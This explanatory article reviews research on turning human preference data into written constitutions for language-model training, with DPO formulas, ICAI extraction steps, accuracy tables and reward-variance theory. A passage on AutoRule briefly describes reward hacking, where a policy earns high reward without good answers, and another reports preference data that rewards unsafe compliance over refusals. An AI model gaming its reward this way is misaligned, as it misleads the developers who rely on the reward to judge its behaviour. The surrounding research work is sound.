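# Do constitutions derived from preference data work as a training signal for aligning language models?

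## How preference data becomes a constitution, and a constitution becomes a training signal

In language model training, a constitution is a set of written principles that a model uses to judge, correct or score answers. Each principle is one instruction, such as "choose the response that is more polite". Developers use constitutions to align models, which means making them behave as people want. People wrote the first constitutions based on what seemed sensible to them. More recently, researchers have begun to derive constitutions from records of which answers people preferred. They either have a language model look for principles that would explain those choices or use the records to select from existing principles.

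The same preference data can train a model directly, and this is the more common practice. Deriving principles first takes extra work and loses information, but it produces a page of text that people can read and edit, and that a language model can apply to answers no annotator has seen. Whether the resulting model is better than one trained directly on the data is an empirical question.

### One preference pair, and the direct route into training

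People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, which is why much human feedback comes as preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer the annotator preferred.

Suppose a tenant asks what to do about a landlord who is keeping the deposit over a carpet stain. Answer A takes a few sentences to suggest asking for an itemised bill, finding the move-in photographs, and sending a letter with a deadline, and it notes that the rules vary by place. Answer B spends five paragraphs on general tenancy law and ends by recommending a lawyer. The annotator picks A, and the label records only that choice. A is shorter and more practical, and it mentions photographs, but the annotator may have picked it for any of these reasons or for a different one.

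The older way of training on such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to reflect its quality. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They adjust the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices that annotators made. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy (the language model being trained) towards answers with a high reward. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, since the reward model is reliable only on answers like the ones it learned from.

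Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. For any reward function, a formula gives the policy that best balances reward against drift: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the formula expresses the reward through the policy. The reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That extra term is awkward, because computing it means summing over every possible answer. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. The result is direct preference optimization (DPO), with this loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

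$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\big(d(y_w) - d(y_l)\big)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } d(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs in the data. π_θ is the policy, and π_θ(y_w | x) is the probability that it produces the preferred answer. π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The logarithm d(y) therefore measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer y. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because a smaller shift in the probabilities is then enough to lower the loss. The loss has no separate penalty for drift, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model constrains it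 implicitly.

A training step on the deposit pair raises the probability of answer A and lowers that of answer B. The size of the push depends on how wrong the policy currently is. It is strong where the implied rewards still rank the rejected answer higher, and weak where they already rank the two correctly by a wide margin. Some arithmetic may help. At the start, policy and reference are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss on the pair is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that, with β at 0.1, training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The difference inside σ is then 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. (An answer is a long string of words, so in practice the ratios move by much more than a factor of two.)

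Some of the evidence discussed later uses odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), a method related to DPO. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) add a weighted penalty to the ordinary loss for imitating the preferred answer. The penalty shrinks as the odds of the preferred answer rise relative to the odds of the rejected one. ORPO runs in a single stage and needs no reference model.

None of these losses includes the annotator's reason for a choice. If annotators tended to pick the longer answer, training makes the model's answers longer, even though nothing in the data shows that anyone wanted longer answers.

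### Constitutional AI as Anthropic first built it

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) similarly object that training typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, and that nobody can summarise their combined effect even when a developer publishes them. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, wrote its aims for harmlessness as a short list of principles and had a language model label harmful answers.

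The procedure had a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. In the supervised stage, the team took an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The assistant criticised its answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrote the answer, and repeated this until each prompt had four revisions. The team then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

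In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model produced two answers to each prompt. The team then gave the pair to a feedback model as a multiple-choice question, with one principle, again drawn at random from 16, as the criterion. They used the feedback model's probabilities for the two options as soft labels, which preserved how close each comparison was. They trained a reward model (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model) on these labels, then used it to train the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning. This is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

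The procedure still used human preferences. The reward model learned from 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 machine-labelled ones for harmlessness. The principles, however, were not derived from preference data; the authors say they chose them in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way".

A year later, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked how short the list could get, and tried a constitution that amounts to doing what is best for humanity. The more general a principle is, the more it leaves to the judge model, the language model that decides which answer fits the principles better. A principle against expressing a wish for power leaves a fairly narrow decision. Under "what is best for humanity", nearly all the ethics has to come from the judge model, which Kundu and colleagues consider a serious drawback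 because nobody can inspect how the model supplies it.

### From labels back to principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, ran the process the other way. Constitutional AI goes from principles to labels, and Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) goes from labels to principles. Formally, they look for

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\; p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

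where p_o stands for the original labels, c for a candidate constitution, and p_M(c) for the labels that a judge model M gives to the same pairs when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of labels that match, and a common name for it is reconstruction accuracy. The constitution may hold at most n principles; Findeis and colleagues settled on five for most of their experiments. Without a limit, a constitution could grow into a list of special rules, one per pair, that fits every label and explains nothing.

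Nobody can search all possible lists of sentences, so the algorithm takes five steps towards the objective.

First, a language model sees one pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice. By default, two differently worded prompts each ask for several principles, because the wording affects whether the principles are general or specific, positive or negative. For the deposit pair, the model might propose "select the response that gives steps the reader can take", "select the shorter response", "select the response that says where the rules vary" and "select the response that mentions photographs of the carpet". The last is useless on any other pair. Henneking and Beger (2025) got a similarly narrow principle when they ran the pipeline for *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*. It favoured engaging with the user's interest in a particular hot sauce.

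The next step is to cluster the candidates by meaning. An embedding model turns each candidate into a list of numbers, placing sentences with similar meanings close together, and a standard algorithm (k-means) groups nearby ones. For example, "Gives steps the reader can take" might be grouped with "offers practical advice", a candidate from another pair.

The algorithm then samples one principle at random from each cluster and drops the rest. Henneking and Beger object to this step. No later step rewrites the principles, so if the sampled one is worded oddly or too narrowly, any better wording in the same cluster is lost. They instead take the principle nearest the centre of each cluster.

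In the testing step, the judge model goes through the pairs again and applies each principle regardless of where it came from. For each principle, it votes for the first answer, the second, or "not relevant". On the deposit pair, all four candidates above correctly lead it to vote for answer A. On another pair, where somebody asks how to cope with a parent's death, the principle about practical steps may well lead it to vote for the answer that the annotator rejected. The algorithm counts the correct and incorrect votes for each principle.

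Filtering comes last. The algorithm discards principles that do not help to reproduce the labels, along with those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the remainder by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top n. With invented counts for 100 pairs, and n set to 2, the result could look like this:

| Candidate principle | Relevant pairs | Correct | Incorrect | Net | Outcome |
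| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives steps the reader can take | 60 | 40 | 20 | +20 | kept |
| Says where the rules vary | 12 | 11 | 1 | +10 | kept |
| Is shorter | 95 | 50 | 45 | +5 | outranked |
| Mentions photographs of the carpet | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | too rarely relevant |

Ranking principles by net votes favours those that apply to many pairs. The principle about practical steps ranks above the one about varying rules, although it is right on two thirds of the pairs it applies to and the other is right on 11 out of 12. The test also scores each principle alone, while the objective concerns the whole list, so the top n principles may not make the best list of n. Two principles that are right on the same pairs, for example, add little to each other. Findeis and colleagues offer an optional second round of clustering to keep the list varied.

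The authors caution that the judge has to interpret these principles, which may be vague or contradict one another. Several different constitutions may also fit the same labels equally well. Even a good fit doesn't prove that the principles explain the annotators' choices. An annotator may have picked answer A out of irritation at the advice to see a lawyer, and that choice would still count as support for the principle about practical steps. A few sentences also cannot capture everything that went into hundreds of choices, and the authors concede that an ordinary reward model may be the better tool where accuracy matters most.

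More important for training, ICAI's objective contains no policy. ICAI searches for the list of principles that best reproduces the preference labels, but it doesn't check how a model trained on that list would behave. The paper does name labelling new data and building readable reward models as possible applications.

Other papers use preference data differently. *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) asks a reasoning model to justify the preferred answer in each pair. The model then extracts rules from the reasoning it wrote before answering, and merges the duplicates. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts with principles from existing constitutions, public surveys and psychological theory, and selects among them by how well each one matches human choices, or by the statistical relations between principles.

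### Four ways to put a constitution to use

A constitution is text, so it doesn't change a model's weights by itself. To train a model on it, developers have to turn it into a training signal, which determines the outputs that training makes more likely.

The most direct way to turn a constitution into a training signal is to have a judge model label new pairs of answers. Kundu and colleagues describe creating prompts, generating two answers to each, having the judge choose between them under a principle, fitting a reward model to the choices, and training the policy against that reward model. The labels can also be used with any method that trains on preference pairs, such as DPO or ORPO. Kyrychenko and colleagues label conversations from a public preference dataset by principle, without revising the answers, and train with ORPO.

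This use of a constitution is very similar to training on the raw data. If the judge picks answer A on the deposit pair, the policy receives the same training example that the annotator's own label would have given it. On pairs that people have already labelled, a constitution with hard labels changes the signal only where the judge and annotator disagree. Any advantage has to come from those disagreements (the judge may overrule a careless label), from human editing of the principles, or from the judge's ability to label new pairs without annotators.

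Critique and revision don't require pairs of answers. If the model gives the tenant something like answer B, it criticises that answer under the principle about practical steps, writes a better version, and then learns to imitate that version. The training signal can therefore include text that neither original answer contained, which isn't possible when existing answers are only relabelled. However, the signal is only as good as the model's ability to revise. Principles extracted by ICAI are worded for comparing answers, so they need rewording for revision, for example from "select the response that gives steps" to "rewrite the response so that it gives steps". Bai and colleagues wrote separate instructions for comparison and revision.

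A constitution can also score single answers and so serve as a reward. In AutoRule, a language model acting as verifier checks an answer against each of K rules and returns 1 if the answer satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. The total reward is

$$r_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i \;+\; r_\theta \;-\; \beta_{\text{KL}}\,\text{KL}$$

where s_i is the verdict on rule i, r_θ the score from a reward model trained on preference pairs, and the last term the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The constitution supplements the raw preference data here and does not replace them. In their training runs Wang and Xiong multiply the fraction of satisfied rules by 10 and subtract 7.5, to bring it onto the scale of the learned reward. An answer that meets eight rules out of ten thus earns 0.5, and one that meets five earns −2.5. They also instruct the verifier to pass a rule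 only if the answer is concise, a condition they attached to every rule by hand. The learning algorithm draws several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Wang and Xiong argue for yes-or-no verdicts as a way to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy finds answers that earn a high reward without being good. A verifier answering a simple question should make fewer mistakes for the policy to exploit than a model grading quality on a continuous scale. The drawback is that every rule carries the same weight.

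Finally, developers can place the constitution in the prompt. Henneking and Beger prepend the extracted principles to each instruction and tell the model that its reply will be evaluated against them. This involves no training, and the effect lasts only as long as the principles stay in the prompt. It is still a useful baseline, because there is little reason to fine-tune on a constitution that works as well in the prompt.

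### Three questions about whether a constitution works

A claim that a constitution "works" may concern prediction, adherence or quality, and each needs its own test.

A prediction test measures how well a constitution's principles reproduce human choices. A judge model follows the constitution on pairs that were not used to extract it, and researchers count how many human labels it matches. Guessing would match 50%. But the judge's training already leads it to favor some answers, so Findeis and colleagues also compare it with the same judge told only to pick the better answer, which is a more informative baseline. Kyrychenko and colleagues apply a similar test, also without training a policy, to one principle at a time and call the result principle-objective alignment.

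Adherence is how closely a trained model's answers follow the principles behind its training. To measure it, Kyrychenko and colleagues give the trained model and a baseline the same prompts, and a judge chooses which answer better follows a single principle. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. On this test, a win rate above one half means that the trained model follows the principle better than the baseline.

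Measuring quality requires a method that does not depend on the constitution, such as human ratings, safety tests, or reasoning benchmarks. A comparison of two models loses this independence if the judge is given the same principles used to train one of them. The win rate then measures adherence to those principles, even if it is reported as quality.

A principle can succeed at any one of the three and fail at another. If annotators tend to prefer long answers, "Select the longer response" would predict their choices well and a model trained on it would follow it easily, but the tenant with the stained carpet would get five paragraphs on tenancy law. A principle that favours truthful answers over confident ones would predict badly if the annotators had rewarded confidence, yet it might still train the better model. A principle may also help a judge choose between two finished answers but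 give a policy little guidance on how to write one.

Models trained with a constitution are usually compared with models that lack this training, so even a clear gain in quality doesn't show whether the constitution works better than the raw preference data. A comparison with DPO on the original labels would need the same starting model, prompts, pairs and loss in both runs, so that only the source of the labels differs.

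## Tests of how well extracted principles predict human choices

Prediction takes the fewest resources to test of the three properties, and it is the one ICAI optimises. Findeis and colleagues tested their constitutions on labels from several sources, each time comparing a judge given the constitution with the same judge without one (the default judge).

### What ICAI reconstructs

The researchers knew the rules behind the labels of the synthetic pairs because they had chosen them. They made three sets of 30 pairs, each labeled by three rules. The rules for the first set favor cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry, choices on which neither people nor language models should lean either way. The rules for the second set favor truthful, helpful and polite answers. The third set flips the labels of the second, so the false, useless or rude answer is preferred.

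The human labels came mainly from three datasets. Four people labelled each of 648 pairs in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions. Findeis and colleagues took the majority label, extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others, then did the same with every label flipped. They also picked two users with different tastes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, and extracted three principles for each. PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics, rated by people of varied backgrounds. The team took one regional group that ranks the model Mistral-7b unusually high and another that ranks Llama-2-7b unusually low, and looked for principles that might explain why.

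The table gives the share of labels each judge reproduced, averaged over six runs. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the synthetic pairs, and GPT-4o judged the rest.

| Labels | Pairs scored | With extracted constitution | Default judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic: cats, colours, ice cream | 30, already seen | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| Synthetic: truthful, helpful, polite | 30, already seen | 92.2% | 100% |
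| Synthetic: the same, flipped | 30, already seen | 84.4% | 0% |
| AlpacaEval | 65 new | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 65 new | 66.4% | 26.9% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped, larger run | 324 new | 61.5% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, user A | 12, already seen | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| Chatbot Arena, user B | 9, already seen | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| PRISM, group A | 30, already seen | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| PRISM, group B | 80, already seen | 61.5% | 57.1% |

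Only the AlpacaEval rows strictly test prediction. In the others, ICAI had to reproduce labels it had already used. Findeis and colleagues accept this because they wanted to explain those choices, not forecast new ones. The Chatbot Arena gains are also small in absolute terms, at about one of 12 pairs for user A and half a pair out of nine for user B.

On PRISM, the constitutions did not transfer from one group to the other. Group A's principles, which mostly ask for concise answers, reproduced only 37.9% of group B's labels, well below chance. Group B's principles, which often ask for more detail, reproduced exactly half of group A's. The principles therefore seem to capture preferences specific to these people that a general sense of quality would miss.

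The largest gain on human data comes on the flipped AlpacaEval labels, where the judge scores 66% with the constitution and 27% by default. The default judge scores 27% because it still prefers the better answer, while the flipped labels favor the worse one. Anyone who knew about the flip could invert the default judge's choices and match 72.3% of the labels. In the larger run, inversion would match about 66%, compared with 61.5% for the constitution. GPT-4o could clearly infer from the extracted principles that the labels were reversed, but the score is no evidence that the principles conveyed anything more specific. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may put the judge into an "opposite persona", which then also decides the pairs that no principle covers.

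The judge must also be able to follow principles that conflict with its training. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 39.5% with the constitutions that GPT-4o had extracted from the flipped labels, only slightly above its 35.9% without them. Anthropic's Claude-3-Opus and Claude-3-Haiku did better, reaching 58.9% and 59.7% with the constitution that had scored highest on the training pairs, compared with 70.0% for GPT-4o.

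Findeis and colleagues also fine-tuned a small reward model, PairRM, on the same few labels. It scored 69.2% on the original AlpacaEval labels, level with the constitution, but only 38.5% on the flipped labels, and 50.0% on them in the larger run. A capable judge with a page of principles can thus pick up an unusual preference from a few dozen pairs where a small reward model cannot, which is an advantage when labels are scarce.

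### Labels that match the judge's own taste

GPT-4o predicted the original AlpacaEval labels slightly less well with the constitution than without it, by four points, or fewer than three of the 65 test pairs. This is probably because its developers had already trained it on similar human preferences. When asked simply for the better answer, it can draw on everything it learned from that training, whereas the constitution compresses such preferences into five sentences. The prompt that Findeis and colleagues used may widen the gap, since it tells the model to choose at random when no principle applies. GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose default choices matched the labels less well, improved slightly with the constitution, from 64.9% to 67.4%.

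Reconstruction accuracy on mainstream preferences is a poor test of a constitution, because a judge that ignored the principles would still score about 73%. Useful and useless constitutions can therefore get similar scores. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the measure most informative where the labels differ from the choices language models make by default.

If a developer has GPT-4o label new pairs under a constitution extracted from ordinary human preferences, most of the labels will be the ones GPT-4o would have given anyway. If a policy trained on those labels improves, the improvement may come from GPT-4o's own judgment rather than the constitution. The developer can find out only with a control run in which GPT-4o labels the same pairs without a constitution. The principles can contribute more when developers want something GPT-4o would not choose by itself, such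 as the concise answers that PRISM's group A prefers.

Harmlessness may be another such case. In a smaller experiment, Findeis and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They extracted constitutions from 100 pairs and had GPT-4o-mini use them to label 1,000 new pairs. The constitutions for helpfulness and harmlessness each beat the default judge on their own kind of data, but neither worked well on the other kind. This is consistent with the data, since for some prompts in the harmless half, the harmless answer is a refusal.

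### Better extraction and the constitution about cats

Henneking and Beger tried to extract better principles from the same kind of data. Their first version takes the most central principle in each cluster, as described earlier, and rewords the prompt to ask for principles that generalise. The second version also groups similar answer pairs before showing them to the language model. It embeds both answers in each pair, subtracts one embedding from the other, and clusters the differences separately for content, style and sentiment. The model then looks for a principle that fits three pairs with similar differences, which makes it less likely to base the principle on a detail of one pair. Findeis and colleagues tried a simpler form of this idea, showing the model five random pairs at a time, with mixed results. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.1% on the flipped AlpacaEval labels but fell on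 two of the three synthetic sets.

Henneking and Beger compared the original ICAI with both versions on three datasets. The first was synthetic. GPT-4o rewrote harmful answers according to five principles from Anthropic's 2022 constitution, and the rewritten answer counted as preferred. The second came from UltraFeedback, where a language model had rated the answers, and included only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The third was an unfiltered sample of the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. As a control, the judge also labelled every test set under an unrelated constitution, adapted from the one about cats and colours.

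| Dataset | Test pairs | Original ICAI | First version | Second version | Cats and colours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 50 | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 62.5% |
| UltraFeedback, filtered | 500 | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 500 | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

On the synthetic pairs, the improvement from 92% to 94% amounts to a single pair. On the harmlessness pairs there is almost no improvement, and the control casts doubt on even the 61%, because an irrelevant constitution reached 56.6% when it should have scored about 50%. Henneking and Beger suspect that on the synthetic pairs the judge avoids choosing harmful answers even when told to set its own judgement aside. The same tendency would explain the control's score.

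The best extracted constitution therefore predicts human choices about 4 percentage points more accurately than rules about cats do, a difference of 21 pairs out of 500. Sampling error alone is about 2 points for each of the two figures. The extracted principles beat a coin toss by nearly 11 points, but the judge beats it by more than 6 with no relevant principles. The pairs are difficult, though. The two answers often differ only subtly, and Henneking and Beger report that people also struggle to infer the preference once the labels are removed.

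The result on UltraFeedback looks much better, at 76% against 47% for the control. But the labels come from a model's ratings, so this tests how well the principles predict a machine's choices, and the filter removed the close cases. The control is also too easy to beat, because rules about cats give a judge little basis for choosing between two explanations of a recipe. A judge told to pick the better answer would presumably score much higher than 47%. The comparison doesn't include one, so it's unclear how much of the 29-point gap is due to the principles. Labels alone also seem to omit useful information. When Henneking and Beger added the numerical ratings to the prompt that generates principles, the first version's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.8%.

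### Putting the principles in a prompt

Henneking and Beger also tested whether their constitutions help a model write better answers. They put the principles in the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and gave it 100 instructions from UltraFeedback. A judge based on GPT-4 compared each answer with the model's answer without the constitution. They excluded eight instructions because the judge had no clear preference.

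One constitution had five principles from the synthetic harmlessness data, and the other had ten from UltraFeedback. Both had a win rate of 46.7% with a standard error of 5.2 points, which is compatible with anything from a clear loss (about 37%) to a modest gain (about 57%). Deriving principles from UltraFeedback, the matching dataset, gave no advantage. After correction for answer length, the UltraFeedback constitution won 48.5% of comparisons and the harmlessness constitution won 52.7%. Both constitutions made the answers shorter, probably because they contain principles about clarity or brevity.

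The test used prompting rather than training, on a model that had already gone through alignment training, so it may understate what a constitution could do for a model with less of that training. Still, the UltraFeedback principles did not visibly help the model answer that dataset's instructions, even though the pipeline that produced them reproduces more than 70% of the dataset's held-out labels.

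### Principles that are too narrow or too vague

A principle as narrow as the one about the hot sauce explains the choice in the pair it came from, but in hardly any other. ICAI tests and filters its principles to remove ones like this. When Findeis and colleagues replaced those steps with random sampling, accuracy on the flipped AlpacaEval labels fell from 66.4% to 40.8%.

Broad principles have a different weakness, as they apply to many pairs but often predict the wrong choice. Findeis and colleagues tested individual principles on about 13,000 pairs from the three human datasets to look for biases. A principle favoring the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" was relevant to about 97% of pairs in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, but matched the human label only 57% or 58% of the time. A preference for numbered lists applied to fewer than one in five AlpacaEval and PRISM pairs, but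 matched the human label on more than 70% of those.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Findeis, report in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that ICAI often proposes principles that apply to almost no pairs, or broad ones so vague that the judge has to decide for itself. Their refinement, ICAI+, tests each candidate early on a small sample and drops the weak ones. For middling candidates, it shows the language model pairs on which the principle succeeded and pairs on which it failed, and asks for a rewrite. The resulting principles apply to more pairs and are right somewhat more often. Yet across three datasets and six model set-ups, accuracy on new pairs rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, with margins of error of about 2 points.

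To measure how much the judge contributes, Clifford and colleagues replaced its overall decision with a majority vote. A model voted on each pair under each principle separately, and the majority decided the label. With the original ICAI principles, majority voting reached 60.7% accuracy on new pairs, against 64.5% for a judge that read the whole list, and the two procedures agreed on only 73% of pairs. A list of principles has no rule for which one takes priority when they conflict. The judge resolves those conflicts using its own preferences, so part of the accuracy comes from the judge. With the ICAI+ principles, majority voting nearly matched the judge (64.6% against 65.5%), and agreement rose to 78%.

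Judgements about which answer a principle favours also depend partly on the model. When two models both rated a principle as relevant to a pair of answers, their judgements matched about 72% of the time. When the same model was asked twice, its judgements matched about 80% of the time.

Applying the same constitution in two reasonable ways changes the labels on more than a quarter of the pairs, and a policy would learn something different from each set of labels. Clifford and colleagues suggest that a person review these pairs before training, because a label that changes with the judge indicates that the constitution is vague or silent about a trade-off.

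### What the principles miss

Extracted principles miss some of what drives human choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how much. They embed the two answers in each pair and take the difference between the embeddings. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites this difference in terms of a few features, then describes each pair with about four features out of 32. A language model names each feature by looking at pairs where it is strong ("uses emojis", for example). The researchers use the preference labels only after this, to estimate how each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

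They scored predictions by the area under the curve, on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. Averaged over seven preference datasets, the named features scored 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. Short descriptions thus capture about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third is a rough estimate of what this method loses in turning preference data into readable statements. The loss could well be greater for mathematics or programming, because the researchers left out questions with an objectively correct answer.

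Movva and colleagues also ran ICAI on five of the datasets and compared its top ten principles on each with the top ten features from their own method. After accounting for length and for one another, 43 of their 50 features were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50 principles. This suggests that many of ICAI's principles are redundant or carry little signal. However, Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method, and they counted useful features without testing how well a judge could label pairs with them.

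The strongest preference Movva and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena, which ICAI missed, was against refusals. Answers that refuse a request have a win rate 31 points lower, and many of the winning answers contain toxic or otherwise unsafe material. A more complete extraction would have produced a principle in favour of complying with harmful requests, which a developer could have removed. They flipped up to 1,000 of the affected labels, and a reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% before.

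ICAI's default filter may add to the problem because it discards principles that a judge finds relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, one feature separates answers that go along with violent or illegal requests from answers that refuse. It occurs in 9% of pairs and lowers an answer's win rate by 14 points. If a judge found the matching principle relevant equally often, ICAI would discard it. Rare but serious cases are much of the reason developers want a constitution, and filtering by frequency makes it more likely that the principles covering those cases are lost.

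### Why several constitutions fit the same labels

Suppose that in 90 of 100 pairs like the one about the tenant's deposit, the more practical answer is also the shorter one. "Choose the shorter response" and "choose the more practical response" then give the same label on those 90 pairs. On the other ten, annotators might prefer the more practical answer six times and the shorter one four times. The two principles' accuracies would then differ by 2 points, which a test on 65 pairs could not detect. But policies trained on the two principles would soon write very different responses.

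*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a general problem in learning from choices: the same choice can fit several explanations. In its example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes influenced the choice and that alphabetical order did not, although the choice fits both explanations. A standard preference model, fitted to the numbers that represent each option, has no way to tell which explanation is more plausible.

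That is an argument for putting principles into words, because language models have picked up a good deal of this common sense and tend to propose sensible reasons. In experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and on films, Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model name ten dimensions that might matter. A preference model confined to those dimensions predicted new choices better than one confined to random directions. Letting participants correct what the model had inferred could improve the predictions further. Answers from language models were harder to describe. Fifteen named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between such answers, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. (This is variation in how the options differ, so it does not mean that the dimensions explain only 6% of people's choices.)

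The same ambiguity shows up in ICAI's output. Findeis and colleagues extracted six constitutions from the original AlpacaEval labels. Three contain principles favouring verbose or redundant answers, but one constitution from the same dataset has a principle favouring concise ones. Clifford and colleagues similarly found that different language models extract constitutions with different content from the same data but reconstruct the labels about equally well.

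Any of these lists may be adequate for summarising a dataset, since each describes the choices that people made. But a trained model also has to answer new prompts, including ones where the explanations predict different choices. Movva and colleagues found an example in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values. Answers that emphasise environmental sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower, even though three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the conversations, the reason seemed to be that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. "Avoid talking about sustainability" and "stay on the topic" would both predict those labels well, but a model trained on the first would also avoid the subject when somebody asks how to insulate a house.

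## Why accurate prediction need not make a good training signal: theory and reward-model experiments

A constitution and the judge model that applies it together act as a reward model, returning a score for one answer or a preference between two. Several research groups have tested whether reward models that predict preferences well also produce good policies, and they found only a loose link. None of these studies trained a policy on a constitution extracted from preference data, so applying their results to constitutions is an inference. The inference is fairly safe where a result follows from the arithmetic of the training algorithm, which uses only the rewards, whatever produced them. It is less safe where a result depends on a particular reward model's errors, because a judge that reads principles may make different ones.

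### Accuracy and reward variance

A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. Reconstruction accuracy is the same measure applied to a constitution and its judge. Suppose a policy gives four answers to the tenant with the stained carpet. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9, and another scores them 0.503, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.497. If that order is right, both models are perfectly accurate.

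They would train the policy very differently. Developers usually run this step with policy gradient methods, which sample answers from the policy and make each one more or less likely according to how far its reward lies above or below the average. With the second reward model, every answer lies within 0.003 of the average, so hardly anything changes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance:

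$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer drawn from the policy π, and r̄(x) is the average reward of the policy's answers to that prompt. The first reward model has a variance of 0.45 on the four answers, and the second has a variance of 0.000005. Answers that the policy almost never gives add almost nothing to the variance, even if the reward model scores them very low.

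Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training, however accurate the reward model is. The time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the average variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward used in training. Earlier work had shown that the gradient shrinks with the variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives shrink too, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly again.

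A second theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives a very high reward to one good answer. Training with the accurate model can take arbitrarily longer to raise the true reward. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models can still work well for training, since both effective and ineffective ones exist at almost any level of accuracy.

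The best teacher also depends on the policy. Imagine two reward models, each of which rewards a single good answer, but a different one. A policy that occasionally gives the first answer improves quickly under the first model and hardly at all under the second, because it practically never produces the answer that the second one rewards. For another policy it could be the other way round. (The proofs about better and worse teachers assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and the whole analysis assumes exact gradients, which nobody can compute for a real language model.)

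To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the dataset. They also built one that ranks every pair as ArmoRM does but has compressed scores. The table shows the reward models that differ most.

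| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

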